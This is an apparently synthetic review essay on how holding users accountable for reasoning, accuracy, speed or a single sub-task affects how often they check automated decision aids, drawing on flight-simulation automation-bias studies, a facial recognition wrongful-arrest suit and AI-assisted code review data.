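# Process, outcome and speed accountability in checking automated decision aids

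## Decision aids, their errors, and what users can be held accountable for

A decision aid alerts a person to events or recommends what to do, but leaves the final decision to the person. Examples include cockpit monitors, programs that rank job applicants, and facial recognition software that proposes a name for a face in a photograph. Their advice is usually right, and people who work with them often stop checking it. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tried to remedy this with accountability, which means telling users that someone will later ask them for an explanation. A supervisor could ask users to account for their reasoning, for the accuracy or speed of their results, or for only one part of the task, and it is less obvious which of these to ask about. Each choice may change how much users check and how many of the aid's errors they catch.

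A lawsuit in Kentucky concerns whether a police detective verified a facial recognition match. Ryan Kilmer of the Florence Police Department was looking for a person who had tried to cash a fraudulent check, and the software pointed to Alain Vizcay Osorio. Osorio went to jail, but prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank when the check was presented. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Osorio accuses Kilmer of relying on the match alone, although under department policy a match is a lead and cannot establish a suspect's identity. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit, a ruling that does not settle whether the accusation is true. In June 2026 CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported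 over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

Anyone who receives such a match can act on it at once, or can first find out where the person was that day and whether a witness recognises him. The second option is verification, which means checking what the aid reports or fails to report against other available information before acting. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, as when a detective drops a good suspect because the software returned no match. A commission error is following wrong advice although other available information contradicts it, which is roughly what Osorio's complaint describes. Users can also err by rejecting correct advice, which is called under-reliance.

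Automation bias is the habit that produces omission and commission errors. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline-style cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described it as using the aid's output as a "heuristic replacement", or mental shortcut, for looking for and weighing other information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the same idea to AI systems, where users favour the system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. The habit doesn't always lead to an error, because a person who never checks will still be right whenever the aid is right, and a careful person can also check and be wrong.

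### The simulated flight task

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues ran several of the early experiments on a computer task that imitates an airline pilot's monitoring work. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes the task in detail. In one of the screen's four parts, the participant uses a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving circle. This tracking task never stops and takes the most attention. Another part is a map on which the aircraft passes waypoints, shown as red and blue triangles. At each one the participant presses the button of the matching colour, as if radioing a position to a tower. A third part shows gauges. When one gauge drifts into its red zone, the participant presses that gauge's button, and when three do so together, the participant presses a reset button. A gauge that gets no response returns to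 normal after ten seconds.

The last part of the screen is the aid, a message window that announces events and recommends how to respond. The experimenters told participants that the aid could miss an event or give a wrong instruction, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Participants could therefore check any message with a glance at the gauges or the map on the same screen.

That makes the errors easy to interpret, since anyone who followed a wrong instruction had the contradicting evidence in view. It also makes checking far quicker and more conclusive than in most jobs. A detective may need days to test a face match, and the witness or bank record used to check it may also be wrong.

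### What the aid gave and what it cost

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing this task with and without the aid. In the NASA report's fuller account, 80 undergraduates, taking part for course credit, each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes and met 100 events in total. Half of the students had the aid, which handled 88 of the events correctly, gave no instruction for six, and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

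On the six unannounced events, students without the aid missed an average of 0.18, while students with it missed 2.44. Both groups faced the same events on the same instruments, so the difference comes from having the aid, not from general laziness about checking gauges. Aided students made even more errors when the aid gave wrong instructions, following an average of 3.92 out of six. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly half followed five or six.

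Ignorance of the aid's faults does not explain this. Every aided student could recall afterwards that the gauges were accurate. On average they guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so they followed it despite underrating it. They did not use the attention they saved to fly better, since their tracking was no better than that of the unaided group, and they found the session just as difficult. Students who agreed in a questionnaire that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of .44 for omission errors and around .6 for commission errors. Because they answered after the session, some may have been explaining their errors to themselves.

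But the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group. Subtracting the ordinary events from the totals shows where the difference arose.

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
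| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Compared with participants without the aid, those who had it gave about eleven more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. The abstract of the 1999 article reports that participants without the aid out-performed those who had it, which is true of the dozen events where the aid failed but false of the session as a whole. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the disparity as cause for alarm about modern cockpit design. The full totals might support a narrower concern about what users do when the aid fails. Removing the aid, or making people so suspicious that they ignore it, would recover the six responses but lose the eleven. Accountability should help users catch more of the bad advice while keeping the benefit of the good.

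The size of the loss deserves a little caution. The experimenters counted an unannounced event as missed only if the student did nothing, so even a wrong button press counted as noticing. This probably explains why the unaided students, for whom those six events were no different from any others, scored 97% on them and only about 82% on the ordinary ones. The lenient scoring applied to both groups, so the gap between them remains. The participants were also students in the 1990s, tested in a single session, and their mistakes could not harm a passenger or a suspect.

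### Accountability and its neighbours

If some users check less because they feel that the aid has taken over the job, the natural response is to make them expect to be questioned. Accountability is the expectation of having to explain or justify oneself to someone who will judge. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, treats it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as a relationship in which an actor owes an explanation to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. Psychologists treat it as the actor's state of mind. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) reviewed research on felt accountability, meaning how accountable people believe themselves to be, which can differ from what a rulebook or an experimenter has told them. People can feel accountable even if no evaluation takes place, as long as they think one might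 and that something good or bad could follow from it.

Responsibility differs from accountability, though people use the words interchangeably. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, describes responsibility as an obligation and accountability as a readiness to account for what one did. Hall and colleagues likewise note that accountability adds an audience outside the person. For example, a pilot alone in a simulator can be responsible for the gauges without expecting anyone to ask about them.

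In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people choose among job applicants using an AI-based dashboard, and told some of them that they were responsible for the decision. These participants did not verify the system's recommendations more intensively than participants who had received only general information. Telling people they are responsible may not change their behaviour in cases where expecting to be interviewed about their decisions would, but the study did not compare the two. Such comparisons are rare. Wilkins searched for published work on accountability among people working with automation and found two studies.

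A bonus for correct answers also resembles accountability because it gives a person a reason to be accurate, but the person doesn't have to answer to anyone. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that in several experiments on accountability for results, participants received money for good results and never met an interviewer. The effects attributed to accountability in such experiments may be partly due to the payment.

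Finally, legal liability is exposure to a court's power to impose a remedy for a wrong. In Bovens's terms a court is a forum, so liability can be one of the consequences of accountability. But liability does not depend on what the person expected when deciding, and it raises questions that have little to do with checking. For example, Kilmer argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law, which bears on whether the detective can face damages at all. A police chief would not need to settle that question to find out whether a detective had verified a match.

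### Accountable for what, and from when

The accountability target is what a person will have to answer for. Patil and colleagues distinguish pure process accountability, in which the evaluator judges only how a person reached a decision, from pure outcome accountability, in which the evaluator judges only the result. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, add a hybrid form, in which the evaluator judges both. They also warn that process accountability ranges from an organisation prescribing every step, as on an assembly line, to the form common in laboratories, where participants learn only that someone will examine the quality of their reasons. A finding about one end of this range need not hold for the other.

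Users can also be held accountable for different outcomes. In the flight task, accuracy means pressing the right button, and speed means pressing it soon. Overall performance covers everything the participant has to do, including the tracking. An evaluator can also ask about a single sub-task, such as the tracking alone. "Outcome accountability" should not be treated as one condition, because in the flight-simulation research that Kupfer and colleagues cite, the accountability that reduced automation bias was for overall performance or for accuracy.

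Timing also matters, because people who already hold a position use their effort differently from people who are still choosing one. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four political controversies, including capital punishment and affirmative action, without a decision aid. Some expected to justify their views to another participant, and some did not. They wrote down their thoughts either before or after marking their position on a scale. Those who wrote first, for a listener whose opinions they did not know, tended to think in more complex ways, weighing several sides and anticipating objections. Accountable people who had already marked their position spent their effort defending it. When people knew the listener's politics, they took the easier option of moving their stated views towards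 his.

All the accountable participants in this experiment learned before taking a position that they would have to justify themselves; only the moment of writing differed. The experiment therefore shows how commitment affects an accountable person's thinking, but does not directly test the effect of learning about accountability late. For that, Hall and colleagues rely on an earlier review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which similarly found that people who learn beforehand that they must answer to an audience of unknown views tend to judge more carefully, while people who learn afterwards tend to produce justifications and excuses. The user of an aid commits by accepting its advice. A participant who hears about the interview before the first trial can still check the gauge before committing, but one who hears about it after the last trial cannot.

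Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that an experimenter can control who must answer to whom and under what rules, while officials have to deal with several audiences at once. A detective, for example, may answer to a supervisor, a prosecutor and the judge who signs the warrant, and the three may want different things.

Suppose a police department tells its detectives in advance what it will judge, and one of them then seeks a warrant based on a match without checking it, as Osorio alleges. A supervisor applying process accountability would ask what the detective did between the match and the warrant. The failure to check would count against the detective just as much if the software had named the right man. Part of Judge Meredith's reasoning is similar. He saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have followed if Kilmer had given "a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio.

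A supervisor who judged accuracy would consider only that an innocent man was jailed. By that standard, a detective who checked three sources and was unlucky also fails, while one who checked nothing passes whenever the software is right. If the department judged speed, the unchecked match would look like good work, since every hour of verification delays the arrest. Under a measure of overall performance, such as a year's solved crimes and wrongful arrests combined, one case like Osorio's might hardly change the figure. A detective accountable for only one sub-task, such as the quality of the photographs submitted to the software, might never be asked about the identification. A hybrid standard would cover both the checks and the arrest, but the department would still have to decide how to treat a careful detective who arrested the wrong man and a careless one who arrested the right one.

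## Why accountability for speed or a single task leaves the aid's errors uncaught

On one view of accountability, people put their effort into whatever they expect to be questioned about. They will check a decision aid more if they expect questions about whether they responded correctly to the events it handles, and less if they expect questions about something else. For example, a detective who answers only for speed has a reason not to check a facial recognition match.

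The best evidence for this view is *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), one of the two studies that Wilkins's search found. Unusually, this experiment compared several accountability targets while the participants had an aid.

### Four targets in one experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 181 non-pilots fly five trials of the simulated flight task. In this version, participants had to consult a second screen to check the aid, so the experimenters could measure checking directly instead of inferring it from errors. Checking also had a downside for participants, who had to stop watching the tracking circle while they looked at the second screen.

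Four of the five groups learned before the first trial that they would have to justify themselves in an interview afterwards. One group expected to justify its overall performance, one its response accuracy, one its response speed, and one its tracking. The fifth group was not accountable.

Participants who expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy checked the aid more and made fewer omission and commission errors. Those who expected to justify their speed or their tracking checked it less than participants who were not held accountable.

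The result for tracking is easy to explain because the aid plays no part in that task, so a participant can track perfectly while missing every gauge. The result for speed is harder to explain, because these participants were accountable for how fast they responded to the same events the aid announces, yet they still checked less. The quickest response to a message is to press the button it names, and looking at the second screen delays this. Holding users accountable for their responses to these events is therefore not enough unless it covers whether the responses were right.

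A speed target could still reduce omission errors by encouraging people to watch for events the aid has missed, because not responding at all is slower than any response. But if the evaluator averages only the responses a person made, missed events don't affect the score.

The overall-performance group did well, although its target included the tracking task. These participants could have checked the aid less and tried to compensate with better tracking, but they checked it more. The aid's failures may have been common enough to affect the overall score. In the 1999 study the aid mishandled 12 of 100 events, which gave anyone who wanted a good score a reason to catch them. In a job where the aid fails once in several thousand cases, a target of overall performance would give people much less reason to look for failures.

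Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed omission errors to lapses of vigilance, and commission errors partly to people not taking the other information into account and partly to their believing that the aid had better judgement. An accuracy target gives people a reason to look at the other information. It is less clear that it would help someone who sees that this information contradicts the aid and sides with the aid anyway.

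Two other studies support the same conclusion, though they compared fewer targets. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* that people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance showed less automation bias in a simulated cockpit. This finding is about felt accountability, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, whatever their supervisor tells them. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Participants with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable participants. People using an aid that is wrong 40% of the time are constantly reminded to check it, so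 the result may not apply to aids that are nearly always right.

Wilkins suggests deliberately using accountability to direct effort. The operator of a complicated drone system can't attend to all of it at once, so a supervisor could hold the operator accountable for whichever duty most needs a person, such as navigation, reconnaissance or flight control. The 2000 experiment gives some reason to think this would work, but people who were accountable for tracking also checked the aid less than people who weren't accountable for anything. An organisation that directs its operators towards navigation should therefore expect them to check the aid less in reconnaissance and flight control, and may need somebody else to watch those.

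### Accountability or just a goal

Every form of accountability in the 2000 experiment concerned results. No group was told that the interviewer would judge only how it had reached its decisions, so the experiment did not compare process accountability with accountability for accuracy.

The accuracy group was not a pure case of outcome accountability either, because its participants expected to justify themselves in person. Someone expecting to justify a wrong answer might well want to be able to say they had looked at the second screen. Some of the extra checking in the accuracy and overall groups may have come from expecting questions about their method, and the experiment can't separate this from wanting to score well.

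Expecting an interview was not enough by itself to make people check more. The speed and tracking groups also expected one, and they checked less than people who expected none.

This fits poorly with the article's own definition of accountability, which Wilkins quotes as "pressure to attend to more information" and to combine it in more complicated ways. By that definition, the speed and tracking groups were hardly accountable, even though they were going to have to explain themselves like the others. Defining accountability as the expectation of having to justify oneself avoids the problem, because it doesn't specify how people will respond to that expectation.

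A more serious difficulty is that goal-setting can explain the results without accountability. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists who developed goal-setting theory, found that people with a specific and demanding goal usually perform better than people who are only trying to do their best. They also found that a goal directs people's effort towards what it names and away from everything else. An experimenter who announces an interview about accuracy tells participants both that they will be interviewed and that accuracy is what counts. If only the goal mattered, participants with an accuracy goal would still check more, and those with a speed or tracking goal would still check less.

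An experimenter would need to add groups with the same goals but no interview to tell the explanations apart. The answer would matter in practice because interviews take time. If goals alone produced the effect, a police department could tell its detectives that it wants accurate identifications, without interviewing them.

Another experiment in Skitka's NASA report gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough. In it, 144 students did the same flight task, alone or in pairs, and the experiment did not involve accountability. All were told to respond correctly and accurately. During training, some were told that they could check the aid against the gauges and the map, and others that they must check every instruction it gave. A third group got the order to check along with an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the aid also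 displayed "Verify" with each instruction.

| Training | Average commission errors, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Participants may check the aid | 3.84 |
| Participants must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Participants must check the aid, and learn about the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Telling the students to check made no reliable difference, and neither did the word "Verify". Only explaining the errors reduced commission errors, and nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The students were told that accuracy was a goal, and two of the groups were explicitly told how to achieve it, yet they still followed a large share of the aid's wrong instructions.

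That result counts against the idea that naming a goal is sufficient, though not decisively. "Respond accurately" is close to the vague encouragement that Locke and Latham would expect to do little, and an order to check is an instruction about method, not a demanding target for results. The experiment doesn't show that adding an interview would have helped. The benefit of explaining the errors suggests that some people checked too little because they did not know what could go wrong. The evidence shows at most that announcing an interview about accuracy worked in one experiment, while an order to verify failed in another that used a different display.

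The participants in both experiments were also amateurs with little to lose and no professional habits. In a related study, assigning accountability to airline pilots made little difference to their errors.

### When a check is worth making

Whether the interview or the goal did the work in the 2000 experiment, the target changed what participants stood to gain from a check. A simple inequality illustrates how. A user who weighs costs against benefits will check a piece of advice when

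p × d × V > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check reveals the error if there is one, V is what a missed error costs the user under the target, and c is the cost of checking. The target has no effect on how often the aid is wrong. It affects V, because it settles which mistakes the user will have to answer for, and it affects c, because it settles how much a lost second matters.

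In the 1999 study the aid gave six wrong instructions in 100 events, so p is about 0.06. The other values here are made up. Suppose a check reveals four out of five errors, so d is 0.8. A user accountable for accuracy might lose 100 points for a missed error and 2 for each check. The expected benefit of checking is then 0.06 × 0.8 × 100 = 4.8 points, more than the 2 points lost by checking, so the user checks. A user accountable for speed might lose only 10 points for a missed error, but 6 for each check because of the delay. The expected benefit is then 0.48 points, far less than the 6 points lost by checking, so the user doesn't check.

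The same calculation applies to users who are accountable for both accuracy and speed and to users who are accountable for neither. The last column of the table gives the error rate above which checking becomes worthwhile.

| What the user answers for | V | c | p × d × V | Does a check pay? | Error rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100 | 2 | 4.8 | Yes | 2.5% |
| Speed | 10 | 6 | 0.48 | No | 75% |
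| Accuracy and speed | 100 | 6 | 4.8 | No | 7.5% |
| Neither | 10 | 2 | 0.48 | No | 25% |

With these numbers, an employer who asks for accuracy and speed together won't get the user to check the aid. The user cares about errors as much as before, but the demand for speed makes checking too burdensome to be worthwhile when the aid is wrong 6% of the time. To restore checking without relaxing that demand, the employer would have to raise the penalty for a missed error above 125.

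The table also suggests why the speed group in the 2000 experiment checked less than the group that was not accountable. Checking isn't worthwhile in either case, but people differ in how much they distrust the aid and how much they care about being right. An unusually suspicious person might put the aid's error rate at 30%, which is high enough to make checking worthwhile without a speed target but far too low with one.

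For someone who answers only for tracking, V is close to zero, so almost any effort spent checking the aid is too much. Checking also takes attention away from the tracking, which never stops. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a review for NASA, describe a similar trade-off in experiments by Dixon and Wickens, whose participants used an imperfect aid to watch for system failures in a simulated drone. When the aid tended to miss failures, participants paid more attention to the gauges and neglected their secondary tasks. If a supervisor had been judging them on one of those secondary tasks, watching the gauges would have counted against them.

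#### Checking an aid that is silent

When the aid gives advice, the user at least knows that a check might be useful. To catch an event the aid has missed, the user has to keep checking when nothing seems to be happening, and will usually find nothing.

In the 1999 study, the eight trials lasted about 67 minutes in total, and four of the six events that the aid failed to announce were on the gauges. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a participant would have had to look about 400 times to be sure of catching all four. Each look therefore had about a 1% chance of coinciding with a missed event. Even at the accuracy target's V of 100, a look is worth only 0.01 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.8. Looking is worthwhile only if the time and effort it takes are worth less than that, which is plausible for a glance at the same screen and less plausible for anything slower.

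Yet the accuracy and overall-performance groups also made fewer omission errors in the 2000 experiment. People may fall into a habit of scanning the instruments, and expecting an interview might strengthen that habit even when a single look has almost no value. They probably don't decide separately whether each glance is worthwhile.

#### What users believe about the aid

A user acts on a belief about p, which may be wrong. The aided students in the 1999 study thought that about 18% of the aid's instructions were wrong, three times the true rate, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. Distrust alone should have led them to check often, but they were not accountable to anyone, so missing an error had little consequence for them. In the table, a person accountable for neither accuracy nor speed would not check until the error rate reached 25%, which is higher than the students' estimate.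 This is only a possible explanation of their behavior, because other values for V and c would give a different threshold.

As expected, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (correlation −.44) and fewer omission errors (correlation −.35). But they gave their estimates after the session, so the influence could also run the other way. A student who checked the gauges would have caught more of the aid's mistakes and formed a lower opinion of it.

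#### A reward for the check itself

Process accountability changes the calculation differently, because the user gets credit for having checked whatever the check turns up. If R is the value of that credit, the condition becomes

p × d × V + R > c

Suppose a check has almost no chance of revealing an error (d = 0.01). With the accuracy values from the table, the benefit of finding errors falls to 0.06, and a user with nothing else to gain would stop checking. If the supervisor's approval of a check is worth 3, the user keeps checking, because 3.06 is more than the cost of 2. This makes process accountability attractive when the aid is very reliable and an accuracy target gives people little reason to check. But such a user would check even if checking could reveal nothing.

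### Output targets in software development

Few employers interview their staff about response times. They more often set output targets, which discourage checking in a similar way because it takes time away from production. In *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012) predicted that crews in NextGen, the American programme to modernise air traffic control, would depend on automation to fly efficient routes and might be reluctant to question it if doing so made the flight less efficient. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that in workplaces generally, time pressure and productivity targets lead people to accept a system's output routinely, particularly once the burden of questioning it exceeds the apparent benefit.

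In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined real work using the records of a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling productivity through AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the shared code. The AI tools therefore acted much like a decision aid, with the checking divided between the author who submitted the AI's code and the reviewer who approved it.

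The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers went from averaging 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026.

Meanwhile, the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share approved without any comment stayed at about half. The share that automated reviewers looked at rose from about 19% to about 84%.

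The total amount of checking increased, which these percentages don't show. For every 100 changes developers proposed in early 2025, they proposed about 310 in April 2026. If the shares apply to roughly the same months, people commented on about 39 of the earlier changes and 65 of the later ones, but the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. Reviewers were doing more work and still falling behind, since there were only 1.5 times as many of them.

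#### Was it the target?

The pattern fits the view that an output target leaves errors uncaught. The company counted every merged change in full, whether or not it contained a mistake. An engineer who spent an hour reviewing a colleague's code added nothing to their own total. In terms of the inequality, the target gave reviewers little reason to fear missing an error, and the growing queue increased the burden of each careful review.

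But the study can't show that the target caused the decline, because every engineer received the same target on the same day and there was no comparable company without one. He and colleagues found that output rose by only about 10% when the target was announced. The larger gains came as individual developers adopted AI tools and used them more, which might have overwhelmed the reviewers even without a target. It is also unclear how far the target counts as accountability. He and colleagues use "mandate" for anything from a stated expectation to an enforced rule, and this one was a stated goal for the whole organisation, which is closer to Locke and Latham's goals than to an interview in which each engineer has to explain a shortfall.

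Reviewers also did not approve the AI's code more readily than other code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. After the target took effect, they attracted about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. Reviewers seem to have been short of time for all changes rather than too trusting of the AI.

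Data from open-source projects also suggest that whether code gets reviewed depends more on volume than on whether an AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked human review in more than 2,000 AI-related code repositories belonging to 224 organisations. About 80% of changes without signs of AI use were reviewed, and this rate held steady. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the study calls fleet operators, the review rate dropped below 30%. However, colleagues had reviewed only about half of these contributors' work even in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written changes, so AI does not explain all of the difference.

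At the company, too, the heaviest users of AI had the most code to review. They roughly tripled their output, while average users gained between 5% and 26% and light users gained nothing. An output target encourages more people to work like the heaviest users, and the added volume can weaken checking even if nobody decides to check less.

#### What reverts can and cannot show

He and his colleagues checked whether more bad code was getting through, as it should have if fewer people were checking. Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of all changes, and across the company their share fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature within a week or two of merging AI-written code.

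This counts against the view that output targets let errors through. Some mistakes break the product so quickly and obviously that somebody has to undo them. If the unreviewed changes had been full of such mistakes, reverts would probably have gone up. The evidence supports the conclusion of He et al. that quality did not suddenly drop.

It supports little beyond that. Someone has to notice that a change is wrong before reverting it, and a company whose engineers read less of their code may notice fewer errors. A security hole can stay in place for years. Developers may also fix a faulty change with another change, which doesn't count as a revert. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold by the end of the study, while all changes per developer grew only 1.8-fold. The researchers could not tell whether the additional fixes dealt with old defects or new ones that the AI had introduced.

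Rapid growth also makes the share of reverts misleadingly low. The company's output grew by an average of about 9% a month. Suppose two in every hundred changes were bad enough to undo and took six months to discover. By then the developers would be merging about 168 changes for every 100 they had merged earlier, so the two reverts would make up only 1.2% of the total, although the code was no better. He et al. mention this dilution, along with the defects, incidents and maintenance problems that a count of reverts leaves out.

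Even an accurate count of reverts would leave several explanations open. The AI's code might seldom have been wrong in ways that mattered, meaning p was low. Human reviewers might never have caught many serious errors, meaning d was low and the company lost little when they stopped looking. The automated reviewers might have caught what people used to catch, although they are decision aids too and somebody would have to check them. Or the errors might still be in the code. To find out, the company would need engineers to carefully examine a sample of the changes that nobody reviewed.

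He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output. Depth is the important part because about half of all changes at this company were already approved without comment, and a busy reviewer could meet a target for coverage alone by approving the rest in the same way.

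## The case for accountability for reasoning

Supporters of process accountability believe that people who expect to explain how they reached a decision gather more information, and weigh it better, than people who expect only to be scored on their results. Nearly all the evidence comes from people working without a decision aid, and later researchers have not always replicated it.

### Why having to explain might lead to checking

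Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger found that people who must explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know tend to anticipate objections. Preparing for an objection usually involves checking whether it is true.

Another argument for accountability for reasoning is that judging people on results makes them think worse. A sound decision can turn out badly, so even careful people have reason to fear being judged on results. Patil and colleagues summarise the theory that this stress makes thinking rigid, while people judged on their procedure feel "socially safe" as long as they can defend what they did. An accuracy target also gives people no guidance on how to be right. In health care, for example, clinicians can learn which steps they could change from measures of process, but not from a poor result.

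In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) set out the same case for intelligence analysts. Its supporters consider it unfair and demoralising to blame analysts for events nobody could control. They also expect blame to make forecasts worse, because analysts will stay close to the consensus or, if they have already committed to a forecast, insist that they were right and only the timing was off. Under American intelligence standards from 2007, analysts should instead describe how reliable their sources are, state their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumption and consider alternatives where appropriate, all of which they can do before anyone knows what will happen.

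If the argument is right, accountability for reasoning should affect each stage of handling a decision aid's advice. Suppose a detective knows that her supervisor will ask how she settled on a suspect, but doesn't know how far the supervisor trusts the software. "The software picked him" is a risky answer, so when a match arrives she notices that she needs more evidence. She finds out where the man was on the day of the crime before she applies for a warrant, while the answer can still change what she does. If his employer says he was at work, she can't leave that out, and has to explain why she believed one source over the other. If she also writes down her reasons as she goes, she will notice when the match is her only reason.

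A detective judged on accuracy has a reason to take the same steps as a colleague who must explain her reasoning. But after fifty correct matches, the detective may decide that she can be accurate without them, while her colleague will still have to explain the next match as fully as the first. The argument is weaker when the software returns no match, because a detective may not think of dropping the lead as a decision. The supervisor would therefore have to ask about dropped leads as well.

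### Abandoning a choice that is going wrong

Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) tested the claim about defending past choices by studying escalation of commitment, which means continuing a course of action despite evidence that it is failing. In a typical experiment of this kind, participants choose an investment, learn that it is doing badly, and decide whether to put in more. Simonson and Staw found that participants accountable for their decision process became less committed to the failing choice, while those accountable for the outcome tended to become more committed to it. Someone who has accepted an aid's diagnosis and then sees a reading that doesn't fit is in a similar position, and may explain the reading away to protect the earlier decision.

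This result now looks doubtful. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021), and classes it as a failure. The researchers followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect. They then strengthened the accountability instructions and recruited more people, but still found none.

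In *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, Moser, Wolff and Soucek obtained a more favourable result and measured something closer to checking. Their analysis covers 76 students who played a manager mentoring a trainee through eight stages. At each stage, the students saw the titles of five or six messages about the trainee, mostly bad news, and could open any of them before deciding whether to keep him. Some students learned that they had chosen the trainee, and some of these also learned that a committee of experts would ask them to explain the quality of their decision process.

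Among the students who had supposedly chosen the trainee, those expecting the committee were less likely to favour good news when deciding which messages to open. This experiment comes closest, of those described here, to showing that process accountability makes people look at information that counts against their own choice. But the instructions that announced the committee also told these students to gather information carefully, so the announcement may not explain the whole effect.

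The difference in what students opened was also concentrated in the early stages, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a user to keep checking the same aid for months. The evidence that accountable students gave up on the trainee sooner is even weaker, because the statistically significant tests also included a third group, which had not chosen the trainee and did not expect any questions.

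### Judging probabilities and learning from cues

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) studied how accountability affects probability judgements. According to De Langhe's *Contingencies* (2011), participants accountable for their process were more consistent and better calibrated than those accountable for outcomes. A person is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen. Calibration matters to someone using an aid because they have to judge how likely each piece of advice is to be right. But Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, point out that the process-accountable participants in the 1996 study also used irrelevant information more often. People preparing for every possible question may find it hard to leave anything out.

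De Langhe's experiments with Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga examined which kinds of thinking improve under process accountability. In the first, 131 students saw 120 pictures of simple mobile phones and predicted how popular each would be with elderly buyers. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons, and after each prediction the students learned the correct figure. Half expected to be interviewed about their strategy and scored on how well they justified it, while the others expected to be scored only on accuracy.

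For some of the students, the features simply added up. Apart from a small random error, popularity was

P = 1 + 3a + 2b + c

where a, b and c are each 1 if the phone has the more popular version of that feature and 0 if it does not. For the rest, De Langhe transformed the same scores:

Q = 7 − ⅔(P − 4)²

A phone with all three popular features scores 7 under the first formula but 1 under the second, where a phone with none of them also scores 1. The average score under the second formula is about 4.65 for every colour, shape and number of buttons, so no feature predicts the score by itself. A student could do well only by learning how particular combinations scored.

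Process accountability helped when the features added up, but made no reliable difference when they had to be considered in combination. The results of a second experiment, with 87 students, had the same pattern. On its additive task, which used a ten-point scale, students accountable for their process had an average error of 2.46, about 10% smaller than the 2.73 for those accountable for outcomes. In a third experiment, with 86 students and only an additive task, the average error was 1.38 with process accountability, about 19% smaller than the 1.71 with outcome accountability.

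The benefit went to students who did poorly on a reasoning test or described themselves as less analytical. The others performed about equally well under either kind of accountability. In the third experiment, De Langhe also fitted two mathematical models to each student's predictions, one that adds up the effects of separate features and one that compares each phone with phones seen before. Among the less analytical students, process accountability made the first model fit better. It did not affect the fit of the second. (Patil and colleagues, in their review, describe outcome accountability as improving performance on the task with combinations, but De Langhe found no reliable difference there.)

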